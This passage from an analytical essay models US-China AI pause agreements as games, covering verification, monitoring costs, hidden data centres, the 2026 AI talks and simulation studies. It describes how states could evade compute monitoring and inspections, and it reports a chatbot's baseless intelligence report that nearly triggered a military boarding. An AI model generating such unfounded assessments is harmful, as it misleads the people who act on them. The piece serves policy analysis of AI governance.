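| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being supportable when its payoff falls below 1.0, which happens once the response window is shorter than 0.383 / 0.056, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time reaches this length at month 18.9. In month 24, the visible gap between the states has not changed and they could still deter a breakout, but they would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

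A fixed inspection standard could therefore fail without anyone relaxing it. Monitors who took ten months to find a breakout would be in time at the start of the pause, but a year later they would be more than a month too late.

The date is very sensitive to the inputs:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
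| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| The leader would get 55% of control in an open race | 10.8 |
| Both states do the same safety research | 25.5 |

Halving the cost would let the agreement last until too little of the planned 36-month pause remained for a breakout to succeed, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting.

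The last row is the most useful for negotiators. Gan's simulations suggest that the risk of catastrophe during the pause falls by about a third if the agreement also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research. In the example, this shortens the critical window to 5.44 months and raises R from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes a breakout less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. The safety programme needs verifying too, but inspectors might check it on the same visits.

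Rivals that are closer to equal have less time to detect a breakout. If a follower six months behind had the leader's compute, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two were level in capability, any breakout would put one ahead at once, so an agreement between them could work only if a small lead was not decisive. The agreement is supportable until month 12.4 if a breakout has to open a 12-month lead to be decisive, but it is never supportable if a six-month lead is enough.

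### How far to trust the clock

The direction of Gan's result is more reliable than the dates. Catch-up time falls whenever the follower does some research of its own and its compute keeps growing, but the critical window depends on payoffs and costs that he invented. Cheaper monitoring or a growing fear of catastrophe could offset the decline in catch-up time. An agreement could also limit compute, which would slow that decline directly.

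Gan assumes that a breakout succeeds when the follower passes the frozen leader. But in his simulation, even if the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the leader is still the first to reach AI that is better than human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The clock therefore applies when a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a state could use it to disable its rival.

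An agreement can fail if the estimated danger is too high, because the threat to restart loses credibility, or too low, because the states have little reason to agree. The risks in the payoff table are lower than those in Gan's simulation of the two countries, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe and a full 36-month pause cuts it to 2.3%. With those higher risks, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race, so S is above P and no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. The threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement is supportable from then until month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the start, but restraint is worth so little that the states stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

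### False alarms

Every finding in Gan's model is true and public. A real monitor sometimes raises an alarm about a state that is complying, and if the alarm restarts the race, compliance is worth less. Let *f* be the chance that this happens within the 12-month window. Complying then pays (1 − *f*)R + *f*P, and the detection needed to deter a breakout rises to

*d* = 1 − (1 − *f*) × (R − P) / (T − P).

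With Gan's payoffs, a 10% chance of a false alarm raises the verification requirement from 32% to 39%, and a 20% chance raises it to 45%. False alarms also make the agreement worth less to the states, which would not sign it if the chance of one were above about 16%.

Requiring confirmation from a second sensor helps. Suppose that one sensor would catch 70% of breakouts but had a 20% chance of falsely flagging a compliant state. If a state could make an accusation only when two such independent sensors both flagged a breakout, it would catch only 49% of breakouts, but the chance of a false accusation would fall to 4%. Both arrangements deter breakouts, but the payoff from the agreement is 2.44 with two sensors and 2.2 with one, before subtracting the cost of monitoring.

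Investigating an alarm also takes time, and delay can end an agreement sooner. If the leader has to wait a month before it can restart, Gan's agreement ends in month 14.8 instead of month 18.9. The best evidence may be unusable too, since a government that learned of a breakout from a spy might not be able to prove it without exposing the spy.

### When inspections expose too much

A refusal to admit inspectors is another noisy signal. Iraq obstructed weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, and senior American officials concluded that it had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that Iraq, which had suspended its programmes by 1996, was protecting Saddam Hussein. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that had hidden the weapons programmes ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated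 earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him.

Monitoring has to reveal enough to make cheating unprofitable, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned, in a war or an arms race, than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman think this problem explains much of the failure of arms control. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of monitoring would always be sufficient, however tempting a breakout was. When they also expose other secrets, there may be no level that satisfies both sides.

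They disagree with Gan about what makes monitoring costly. They think the budget for inspectors is usually negligible compared with the cost of arming and rarely decides whether states reach an agreement. Gan counts only that budget and acknowledges leaving out the security cost, but his formula can still illustrate its effect. If what each state learned from inspections raised its T from 3.2 to 3.6, the critical window would grow to 9.9 months and the agreement would end at about month 7. If T rose to 4, the agreement could not begin. More monitoring of this kind could make an agreement less stable, which never happens in Gan's version.

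The severity of the problem depends on what else an AI data centre holds, which may include a company's most valuable models, its customers' data and work for intelligence agencies. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are so closely mixed that monitoring would intrude on both military and economic secrets. This is a strong argument against trying to verify how a rival's armed forces use AI. It is a weaker argument against capping the size of training runs, because an inspector would need to know how much computing a site had done but much less about its purpose.

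States can also design inspections that reveal less. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, a sensor at a factory showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without exposing the details of other missiles. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a similar device for AI, which would sit on a data centre's link to the outside world and record the traffic for later checks that both sides could trust. The design is still only schematic. A neutral inspectorate is another option, if both sides believe that it would report violations and that spies could not infiltrate it.

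Politics affects how much monitoring rivals will accept. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. After such upheaval, rivals that had relied on informal understandings hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while those that had expected deception may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. The United States and China look more like the rivals that expect deception, which suggests that a lightly monitored agreement on AI would satisfy neither country.

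### What could inspectors check today?

Ideally, a treaty would ban dangerous AI and inspectors would look for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that this is impossible for now, because people understand the dangers too poorly, and uses large training runs as a proxy. Verification then mostly means tracking compute. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks: confirming that states use their declared compute as they say, and that there is no undeclared use.

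New chips are the easiest part to verify. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and one firm makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored site, if the governments concerned allowed it.

Chips already in use are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. Identifying a chip's owner also doesn't always reveal where the chip is.

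Whether anyone could find a hidden data centre depends on its size. The table gives sizes in the equivalent of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. The last column assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and shows how long a site would take to reach 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk:

| Chips | Power | Can satellites find it? | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
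|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes, and it would be difficult to conceal | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually, from its large cooling plant, unless someone conceals it | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Rarely, because its cooling looks like a hospital's or a hotel's | 9.5 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No, because it fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years |

The limit of about 10,000 chips comes from a single study, where a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state works hard to conceal them.

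Gan, however, assumes that the follower breaks out using its whole normal research programme. A hidden site would have only a small part of that computing power, so it would take longer to catch up, and the response window might be longer than he assumes. To break out at full speed, a state would probably have to misuse data centres its rival already knew about.

Checks at known sites therefore matter at least as much as the search for hidden ones. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms for readiness. Physical inspections, rough power monitoring and cloud providers' records are available now. Software can recognize AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but only where the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work, and no published study gives a false-alarm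 rate for detection from power use. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of permitted jobs, inspectors would have 50 false alarms to investigate for every 1,000 permitted jobs they checked.

Nobody can yet prove to a rival exactly what a large cluster has computed. Security features on current chips can certify the work of a single chip, but a frontier training run uses thousands. Mathematical proofs of training and meters built into chips both need more research. According to Baker and colleagues, a determined state could probably get around checks based on chips, network taps or power sensors until that research succeeds. They see whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary espionage as the methods available soonest. How well these work would depend on how loyal a secret project's staff were and how many it needed, and a project run mostly by AI systems would need fewer.

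Violations become harder to detect as researchers find more efficient ways to train AI. A given capability then takes less compute, so a treaty has to lower its compute threshold to keep covering the same danger. A violation that takes 100,000 chips today may later take 1,000, and satellites will be of little help in finding one that small. Methods that spread training over many small sites also make violations harder to detect.

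Governments have so far agreed to very little that they could verify. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Two months later their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. Researchers from both countries are cooperating on verification. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that it could widen the range of risks on which the two governments can work together.

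Verification technology will take longer to set up than a dialogue. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop meters built into chips, and that enough of the new chips would come into use four years after that. Work begun in 2027 would therefore finish between 2032 and 2035. An agreement signed before then would have to rely on inspectors, power meters and informants.

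## How do governments appear to rank the outcomes?

Governments have to want an agreement before inspectors can check whether they are keeping it, and whether they want one depends on how they rank T, R, P and S. Outsiders can't observe that ranking, so analysts have to infer it from what officials say and do. Most of the evidence fits more than one game.

### What the evidence can reveal

If a government races while it expects its rival to race, it probably prefers a race between both (P) to holding back alone (S). Its choice is weak evidence of how much it fears a catastrophe, because in the RAND model even a government that fears one greatly will race if its rival does.

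To tell a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt, an observer has to compare T with R, which requires knowing what the government would do if its rival held back. Neither the United States nor China has halted frontier development, so neither has had to make that choice in public. To recognize deadlock, the observer has to compare R with P, and the best clue is whether the government seeks a limit that would bind both sides.

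Each kind of evidence bears on some of these comparisons, and each can mislead:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Official statements | Which dangers and prizes leaders have in mind | Leaders also speak to impress voters, companies and rivals |
| Spending | How much a government will pay to stay in the race | Companies provide much of the money, and most data centres also serve ordinary customers |
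| Export controls | How much it fears its rival's progress | A leader that wants to win and one that wants time to be careful may both impose them |
| Negotiating positions | Whether it prefers some joint limit to racing | It may refuse an offer to get better terms, or because it doubts that anyone could enforce the deal |
| Opinion polls | What voters would accept | Voters don't make the decision, and pollsters rarely specify what the rival does |
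| War games | How people behave under pressure | The designers choose the prizes and the dangers |

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The question did not mention China, so some people who favored these rules may have imagined both countries slowing down (R) and others only the United States (S). The difference matters because a player in a stag hunt ranks R highest and S lowest.

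Historians eventually get better evidence. Fearon, for example, could read what Dulles wrote in 1955 about holding out for better terms. For AI, the nearest substitute is leaks. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported in May that leaks from inside the American government made the rivalry with China look even more hostile than its public sanctions and accusations did.

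### The United States

President Donald Trump's administration published *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan, in July 2025. In it, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan directed agencies to remove regulations that slow AI, speed up permits for data centres and tighten controls on chip exports. It also supported research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and tests of frontier models for national security risks. So the administration saw some danger and intended to manage it while racing.

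Trump has since been more explicit, saying that the main thing that matters in the AI race is beating China, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In September 2026, when he and President Xi Jinping agreed on an alert system for AI incidents, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

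That remark is about as close as a leader has come to stating a ranking, but it can be read in two ways. If Trump assumed that China would keep racing regardless, he was putting P above S, as a state would in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or deadlock. If he meant that he would keep racing even if China stopped, he was putting T above R, which rules out a stag hunt. The first reading is less informative, since it fits all three games, but it seems more natural because new American guardrails would mainly bind American companies and would do nothing to slow China.

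Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side of the AI talks with China, describes mixed motives. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports on his November 10 speech in New York. He said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, and that their dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

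In September, Bessent suggested that later talks might cover AI agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026)). Both governments have an interest in preventing these. But they could cooperate to keep weapons from terrorists while racing each other as hard as before, so Bessent's list doesn't show that he prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. His mention of uncontrollable agents is stronger evidence that he does, because a race makes them more likely. But he spoke of protocols for responding to such agents, which would be useful even to governments that had no plans to slow down.

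Ten days after the speech, Bessent said in an interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This plainly ranks P above S. On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Yet the administration still licenses sales of Nvidia's second-tier H200. A government that cared only about its lead would probably have stopped those sales too, so other interests evidently matter. Bessent had also voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he played them down in the interview, so "the American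 ranking" may be an average of several people's rankings.

### China

Chinese leaders rarely talk about winning. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

Other officials emphasize access and equal standing. On November 16 a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries. Spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of all humanity and objected to ideological dividing lines and closed, exclusive circles, China News Service reported. In September her colleague Guo Jiakun called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" and wanted the United Nations to have a central role in a fairer system of governance.

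Taken at face value, these statements imply that China prefers R to P. But a follower would say the same in almost any of the games. China would gain from wider access to chips and models whether or not it feared a catastrophe, and it has more influence at the United Nations than in a group that Washington selects. China doesn't offer to limit its own development in any of these statements. Xi's call for human control doesn't imply slowing down, since a government may believe it can advance quickly and stay in control.

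China's conduct does not look like restraint either. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200 chips because China was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If that is the reason, China is preparing to race without American help. Axios reported in May that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had alleged in a memo that Chinese entities were stealing American companies' frontier AI on an industrial scale. In September three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's. Such copying would show that China wants to catch up, though the accusers have their own reasons to portray China that way.

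*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion piece by Edemilson Paraná in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, comes closest to naming a game. It describes a "technological security dilemma" in which American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and Chinese advances then convince Washington that it needs stronger restrictions and faster development. If each side assumes that restraint would only let the other move ahead, acceleration looks rational to both, even if neither wants uncontrolled escalation.

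This article describes the race as a player in a stag hunt would. It is one writer's opinion, so it doesn't establish what Xi thinks, although the editors of a state magazine were willing to print it. The diagnosis also suits China, because if American restrictions feed the spiral, the obvious remedy is to relax them, so a Chinese government with prisoner's dilemma payoffs would also have good reason to publish the article.

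### Britain and the European Union

Burnham's calls for humans to stay in control, and his proposed compact, suggest that Britain, like other countries with little chance of winning, would prefer the two leading states to race less. They are weak evidence of what Britain would do if it were ahead.

The European Union has gone further by passing a binding law. Its AI Act requires the developers of the largest general-purpose models to test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, whatever other countries do. The Act does not clearly show that the Union prefers S to P. It also binds foreign companies that sell in Europe, so it burdens the Union's American competitors as well as its own developers. It exempts military uses. And because European developers are well behind the leaders, the Union gives up only a small chance of winning. The Union may have acted because it fears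 AI, or because it is behind and wants to regulate a market that others dominate.

### The talks of 2026

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, the first visit by an American president in nine years. Fudan University's centre for AI governance (2026) judged that the meeting had helped make dialogue on AI more pragmatic. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, written by specialists based in the United States, was less confident and described the promise of the newly announced channels as uncertain.

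The first AI dialogue followed in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). A recent scare may have helped bring it about. On September 18, CNN reported that in the spring an American military analyst had used an AI chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot's report said the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already on their way for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report, found it baseless, and stopped the mission. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, notes that the trade negotiators met two days after the story broke. Neither government has connected the two events, so the link is inferred only from the dates.

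Xi then visited Washington from September 23 to 25. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's official list of results. The seventh of the eight establishes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) lists the same item as the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with a channel for "SI incidents".

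The American name for the dialogue is misleading. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general. The dialogue therefore covers today's chatbots as well as any future system that outperforms people at nearly everything. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the new term, but China's list uses "AI" throughout. Different names needn't prevent productive talks, but if the two governments can't give matching accounts of what they agreed to call the subject, they may find it harder to agree on what counts as an incident.

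That question was still open when the talks resumed. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added on November 17 that it was also unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. The two armed forces also promised to complete a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

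Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) the same day.

Bessent announced the most substantial result on television the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Xinhua's Chinese-language account includes Xi's general call for human control and Trump's wish for more cooperation on farm products, energy and superintelligence, but nothing about military decisions. The public evidence for the understanding is therefore an American official's description. There is no joint text and, as Udinmwen noted, no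 explanation of how it would work.

Perhaps Xi agreed and his officials left it out, or perhaps Bessent made something vaguer sound definite. The claim is plausible, because in November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would extend that principle to conventional war, though how far depends on the word "major", which could exclude a single drone strike or a cyberattack. Even full compliance would not show how a government ranks racing and restraint, because it could keep a person involved in every military decision while building the most capable AI it could.

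Neither China's list of results from September nor its account of Shenzhen contains a provision for inspections or any limit on the size of training runs, the amount of compute or the capabilities of new models. Chip export controls are the policy that does most to hold China back, but Huxiu reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had said they were not on the agenda for the September talks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

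### Forty-three simulated races

Neither government has faced the choice that would show which game they are playing, so some researchers have put that choice to other people. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

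Players usually formed four teams, two for states and two for technology companies. In each turn, every team chose up to two policy actions of any kind and divided its research effort among branches of AI. The teams chose without knowing the others' choices, and could keep some of their own secret afterwards. A facilitator then decided the results. The race ended with "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A dice roll usually determined whether this AI was safe.

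The companies generally raced. They stressed safety to governments but often neglected it themselves. States tended to back their own companies, so the players split into an American bloc and a Chinese one. Several teams often reached the final technology in the same turn. In other sessions, the losing side used force to stop the winner from deploying its AI, much as advocates of deterrence by sabotage would predict.

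Cooperation was difficult and usually came late. When players portrayed the two countries' leaders more realistically, races often led to negotiations near the end of the game, but under time pressure these usually failed to satisfy both states. Even when players reached a hasty agreement, somebody often broke it, and the session ended in cyberattacks or fighting. The facilitators also saw deception. For example, the Microsoft team signed a treaty against advancing capabilities until safety research was complete, then secretly advanced them anyway. The best results came when players recognized the danger early, built trust over years of game time, and agreed on treaties with rigorous verification.

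We would expect late defections in a prisoner's dilemma, where a player gains by cheating, but they would also occur in a stag hunt if each player feared that the other was about to cheat. A player who breaks an agreement in the closing minutes has no future cooperation to lose, whereas governments seldom know which round is the last. If AI could deliver a decisive victory, however, there would be a last round, and the game's ending would be more realistic than this difference suggests.

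Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran the sessions, decided what the players' actions achieved and wrote the paper. They had filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 sessions and relied mainly on memory for the rest. At least 39 sessions included people with expert knowledge of AI, but the players came largely from circles already worried about its dangers. All five conference games took place at effective altruism meetings, where that worry is common. Twenty-one sessions were held in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, though players in China may have joined the eight remote sessions.

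A deeper problem is that the designers built some of the results into the rules. Each team had its own conditions for victory, and all of them shared certain conditions for defeat. The designers also had companies run ahead unless governments acted early. The players' behaviour therefore shows how people respond to these payoffs, but it can't show that real governments have them. The sessions are better evidence about process. They suggest that even people who take the danger seriously may start negotiating too late, which is a reason to doubt that fear alone would produce an agreement.

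The facilitators' own views changed too. They became more worried that fear of AI could start a war between states, and more willing to accept China winning the race if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. In payoff terms, they came to see S as less terrible if somebody could guarantee that autonomy.

### Which rankings survive?

American companies do most of the racing on the American side, but their government could restrain them and has chosen not to. China's government is supporting an effort to catch up. If both governments understand what they are doing, their conduct and statements narrow the possibilities as follows:

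| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Deadlock** (T > P > R > S) | Fits well: Trump rejects global regulation, and his officials have proposed no joint limit | Possible: China calls for cooperation but has offered no limit on its own AI |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** (T > R > P > S) | Fits, if officials doubt that anyone could enforce a limit | Fits, for the same reason |
| **Stag hunt** (R > T, P > S) | Fits only if officials have little trust in China | Fits, if officials have little trust in the United States |
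| **Chicken** (T > R > S > P) | Unlikely, unless officials still expect China to give way | Unlikely: China continues although the United States refuses to slow down |
| **Harmony** (R > T, S > P) | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The evidence fully rules out only harmony, since neither government is holding back. The case against chicken is strong but incomplete. Few leaders have announced their course as loudly as Trump, so if the Chinese government were playing chicken, it should have given way by now. It has kept going, but it might be waiting for Trump to change his mind or for his successor to take office.

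The three remaining rankings all predict the current race. For the United States, deadlock or a prisoner's dilemma seems more likely than a stag hunt. A state in a stag hunt gains by telling its rival that it would stop if the rival did, and American officials have had three summits in which to make such an offer but have announced none. Harrison Wagner's advice is to suspect deadlock first, and it applies here, though Fearon's work adds that the leading state may be waiting for better terms. China's statements favour mutual restraint (R) over a mutual race (P), so they fit a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma better than deadlock. But China has given up very little so far to back them, and a state that is behind has good reasons to praise cooperation that it might not practise if it were ahead.

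The two countries may rank the outcomes differently, and deadlock preferences on the American side alone would be enough to prevent a bargain. The most important unknown is therefore whether American leaders think a joint slowdown would be better for their country than the present race. Trump's remarks about guardrails don't answer this, because they concern what the United States would do alone.

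The incident channel doesn't show how governments rank the outcomes either, because two governments in deadlock, a stag hunt or a game of chicken would all want to avoid a war that began with a chatbot's mistake about a cargo ship. Their responses to a proposal for a short, verified pause on equal terms would reveal far more. A government in deadlock would reject the pause however good the verification was, while one in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt might accept, provided it could monitor the other side.

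## How does the game change as AI grows more capable?

A government that would reject a pause this year might accept one in two years, because the dangers and rewards of AI both grow as it becomes more capable. Each new generation of models also gives rivals another chance to choose between restraint and racing, and each rival can base its choice on what the other did last time.

### How retaliation sustains restraint

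Robert Axelrod (2000) explains that even two egoists can cooperate through reciprocity if they don't know when their game will end. He calls the basis for this cooperation the "shadow of the future". In the harshest form of reciprocity, which game theorists call grim trigger, each state holds back until the other races once, and then races forever.

Suppose two states play the same prisoner's dilemma every year, and each values next year's payoff at a fraction δ of this year's. Permanent restraint is worth R / (1 − δ). A state that breaks it gets T once and P in every later year, which is worth T + δP / (1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if

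δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

In the RAND example with *c* = 1 (T = 6.6, R = 6, P = 5), the threshold is 0.6 / 1.6, or 0.375. A state that breaks the agreement gains 0.6 this year and loses 1 in every year that follows. The chance of detection had to reach the same 37.5% to deter a breakout, because the violator also risked getting P instead of T.

The weight δ combines patience with the chance that the game continues. A government that discounts next year by 5% and sees a 10% chance that the rivalry will end before then has a δ of 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, which is more than enough. But the threat fails if both states know which round is last. Neither has anything to lose by racing in that round, so neither has anything to lose by racing in the round before, and so on back to the start.

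### A race with a finishing line

The arrival of AGI could be the last round of a repeated game, and nobody knows when it will come. Abraham and colleagues add this to their model by assuming that in each round AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*. If it fails to arrive, the two countries collect interim gains, such as the profits from slightly better AI, and play again. When AGI arrives, they get the payoffs of the one-shot game and the race ends.

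On average, they collect the interim gains *p* / (1 − *p*) times, which is nine times if *p* is 90% but only once if *p* is 50%. These gains therefore count for less when the finish is nearer. Suppose first that each country must choose one policy and keep it until AGI arrives, which rules out retaliation. Restraint must then bring higher interim gains than racing alone would, by enough to outweigh the 0.6 that racing adds at the end. The difference must be at least 0.07 a round if *p* is 90%, and 0.6 if *p* is 50%.

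Retaliation makes restraint easier to sustain. Leave the interim gains aside for a moment. A country that starts to race gains T − R if AGI arrives in that round, and loses R − P if it doesn't, because its rival will race from then on. It therefore keeps to restraint if *p* is at least (T − R) / (T − P), the same formula as before with *p* in place of δ. In the RAND model R − P is *c* and T − P is (0.5 − *x*)(A − B), the value of a head start, so the condition becomes

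chance that AGI arrives in a round ≤ *c* / [(0.5 − *x*)(A − B)].

The limit is 62.5% in the running example. If winning were worth 30 instead of 10, it would fall to 18%.

A round here is the time a rival needs to notice the racing and respond. Suppose A = 30 and AGI is equally likely to arrive in any month, with an average wait of two years. Restraint can last if each country can respond within 4.7 months, or within 2.4 months if the average wait is one year. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner, who argues similarly that arms control would be extremely unstable close to superintelligence because "breakout" would be too easy.

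The interim gains can help or hurt. Suppose that each round without AGI brings a country 0.3 under mutual restraint and 0.5 if it races alone. What matters then is how much mutual racing brings:

| Chance that AGI arrives in a round | Restraint sustainable if mutual racing brings 0.2? | Restraint sustainable if mutual racing brings 0.4? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Yes | No |
| 20% | Yes | Yes |
| 50% | Yes | Yes, barely |
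| 60% | No | No |

In the last column, the countries are in a deadlock over the interim gains, because faster progress makes both of them richer. When AGI is far off, those gains matter most and neither country wants to slow down. When AGI is very close, each is tempted to reach it before the other can respond. Restraint is possible only when the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is between 12% and 54%.

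These limits are probably too generous. Abraham and colleagues keep *p* fixed, although they acknowledge it may fall as knowledge accumulates. In their model, racing doesn't bring AGI closer, and a country that cheats for one round carries no lead into the next. A real violator would keep the progress it had made, so later retaliation would hurt it less.

### Reciprocity near the finish

*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) reached a similar result without assuming that anyone looks ahead. In its evolutionary model, developers tend to copy whatever strategy has done best. Each race offers a small benefit at every step and a large prize at the end. Developers who skip precautions move 1.5 times as fast but may lose everything in a disaster, and the risk grows with the share of steps at which they skip them. Some developers always take precautions,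 some never do, and others start by taking them and then copy their opponent's last move.

If the race has 100 steps, the prize of 10,000 is much larger than the benefit of 4 per step, and reciprocity doesn't help. A developer that is unsafe from the start gets ahead on the first step. A reciprocator copies it from then on but never catches up, so it loses the prize. When skipping all precautions carries a 75% risk of disaster, 81% of developers end up always unsafe. If the race has a million steps, the prize adds little to the value of each step, and that share falls to between 13% and 20%. Reciprocators then do better than developers that are always safe, if unsafe work is hard to detect.

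For a near finish, Han and colleagues derive two limits on the risk. At a speed of 1.5, universal safety is better for everyone than universal haste once the risk passes 33%, but developers adopt it only above 78%. Their payoffs can be translated into the games used here:

| Risk from skipping all precautions | Game | What most developers end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Deadlock | Racing |
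| 33% to 67% | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing |
| 67% to 78% | Stag hunt in which mutual racing is risk-dominant | Racing |
| Above 78% | Stag hunt in which mutual restraint is risk-dominant | Restraint |

The disaster in this model harms only the developer that caused it, and real governments don't choose policies simply by copying whoever did well last time. But people do reciprocate. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players copied an opponent's unsafe choices, and those who began unsafely were somewhat more likely to stay unsafe. Reciprocity can therefore spread racing as easily as restraint, and a short race leaves little time to recover from a bad start.

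Han and colleagues also warn that advertising AGI as imminent could speed up the race and reduce precautions. A government that believed the race was nearly over would have less reason to expect reciprocity to work, whether or not it was right.

### When capability outruns safety

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models AI development as a race with no finishing line. AI becomes dangerous once it outpaces safety research, and the danger may grow as the gap widens. A pause doesn't end the danger immediately, because existing AI remains dangerous until safety research catches up.

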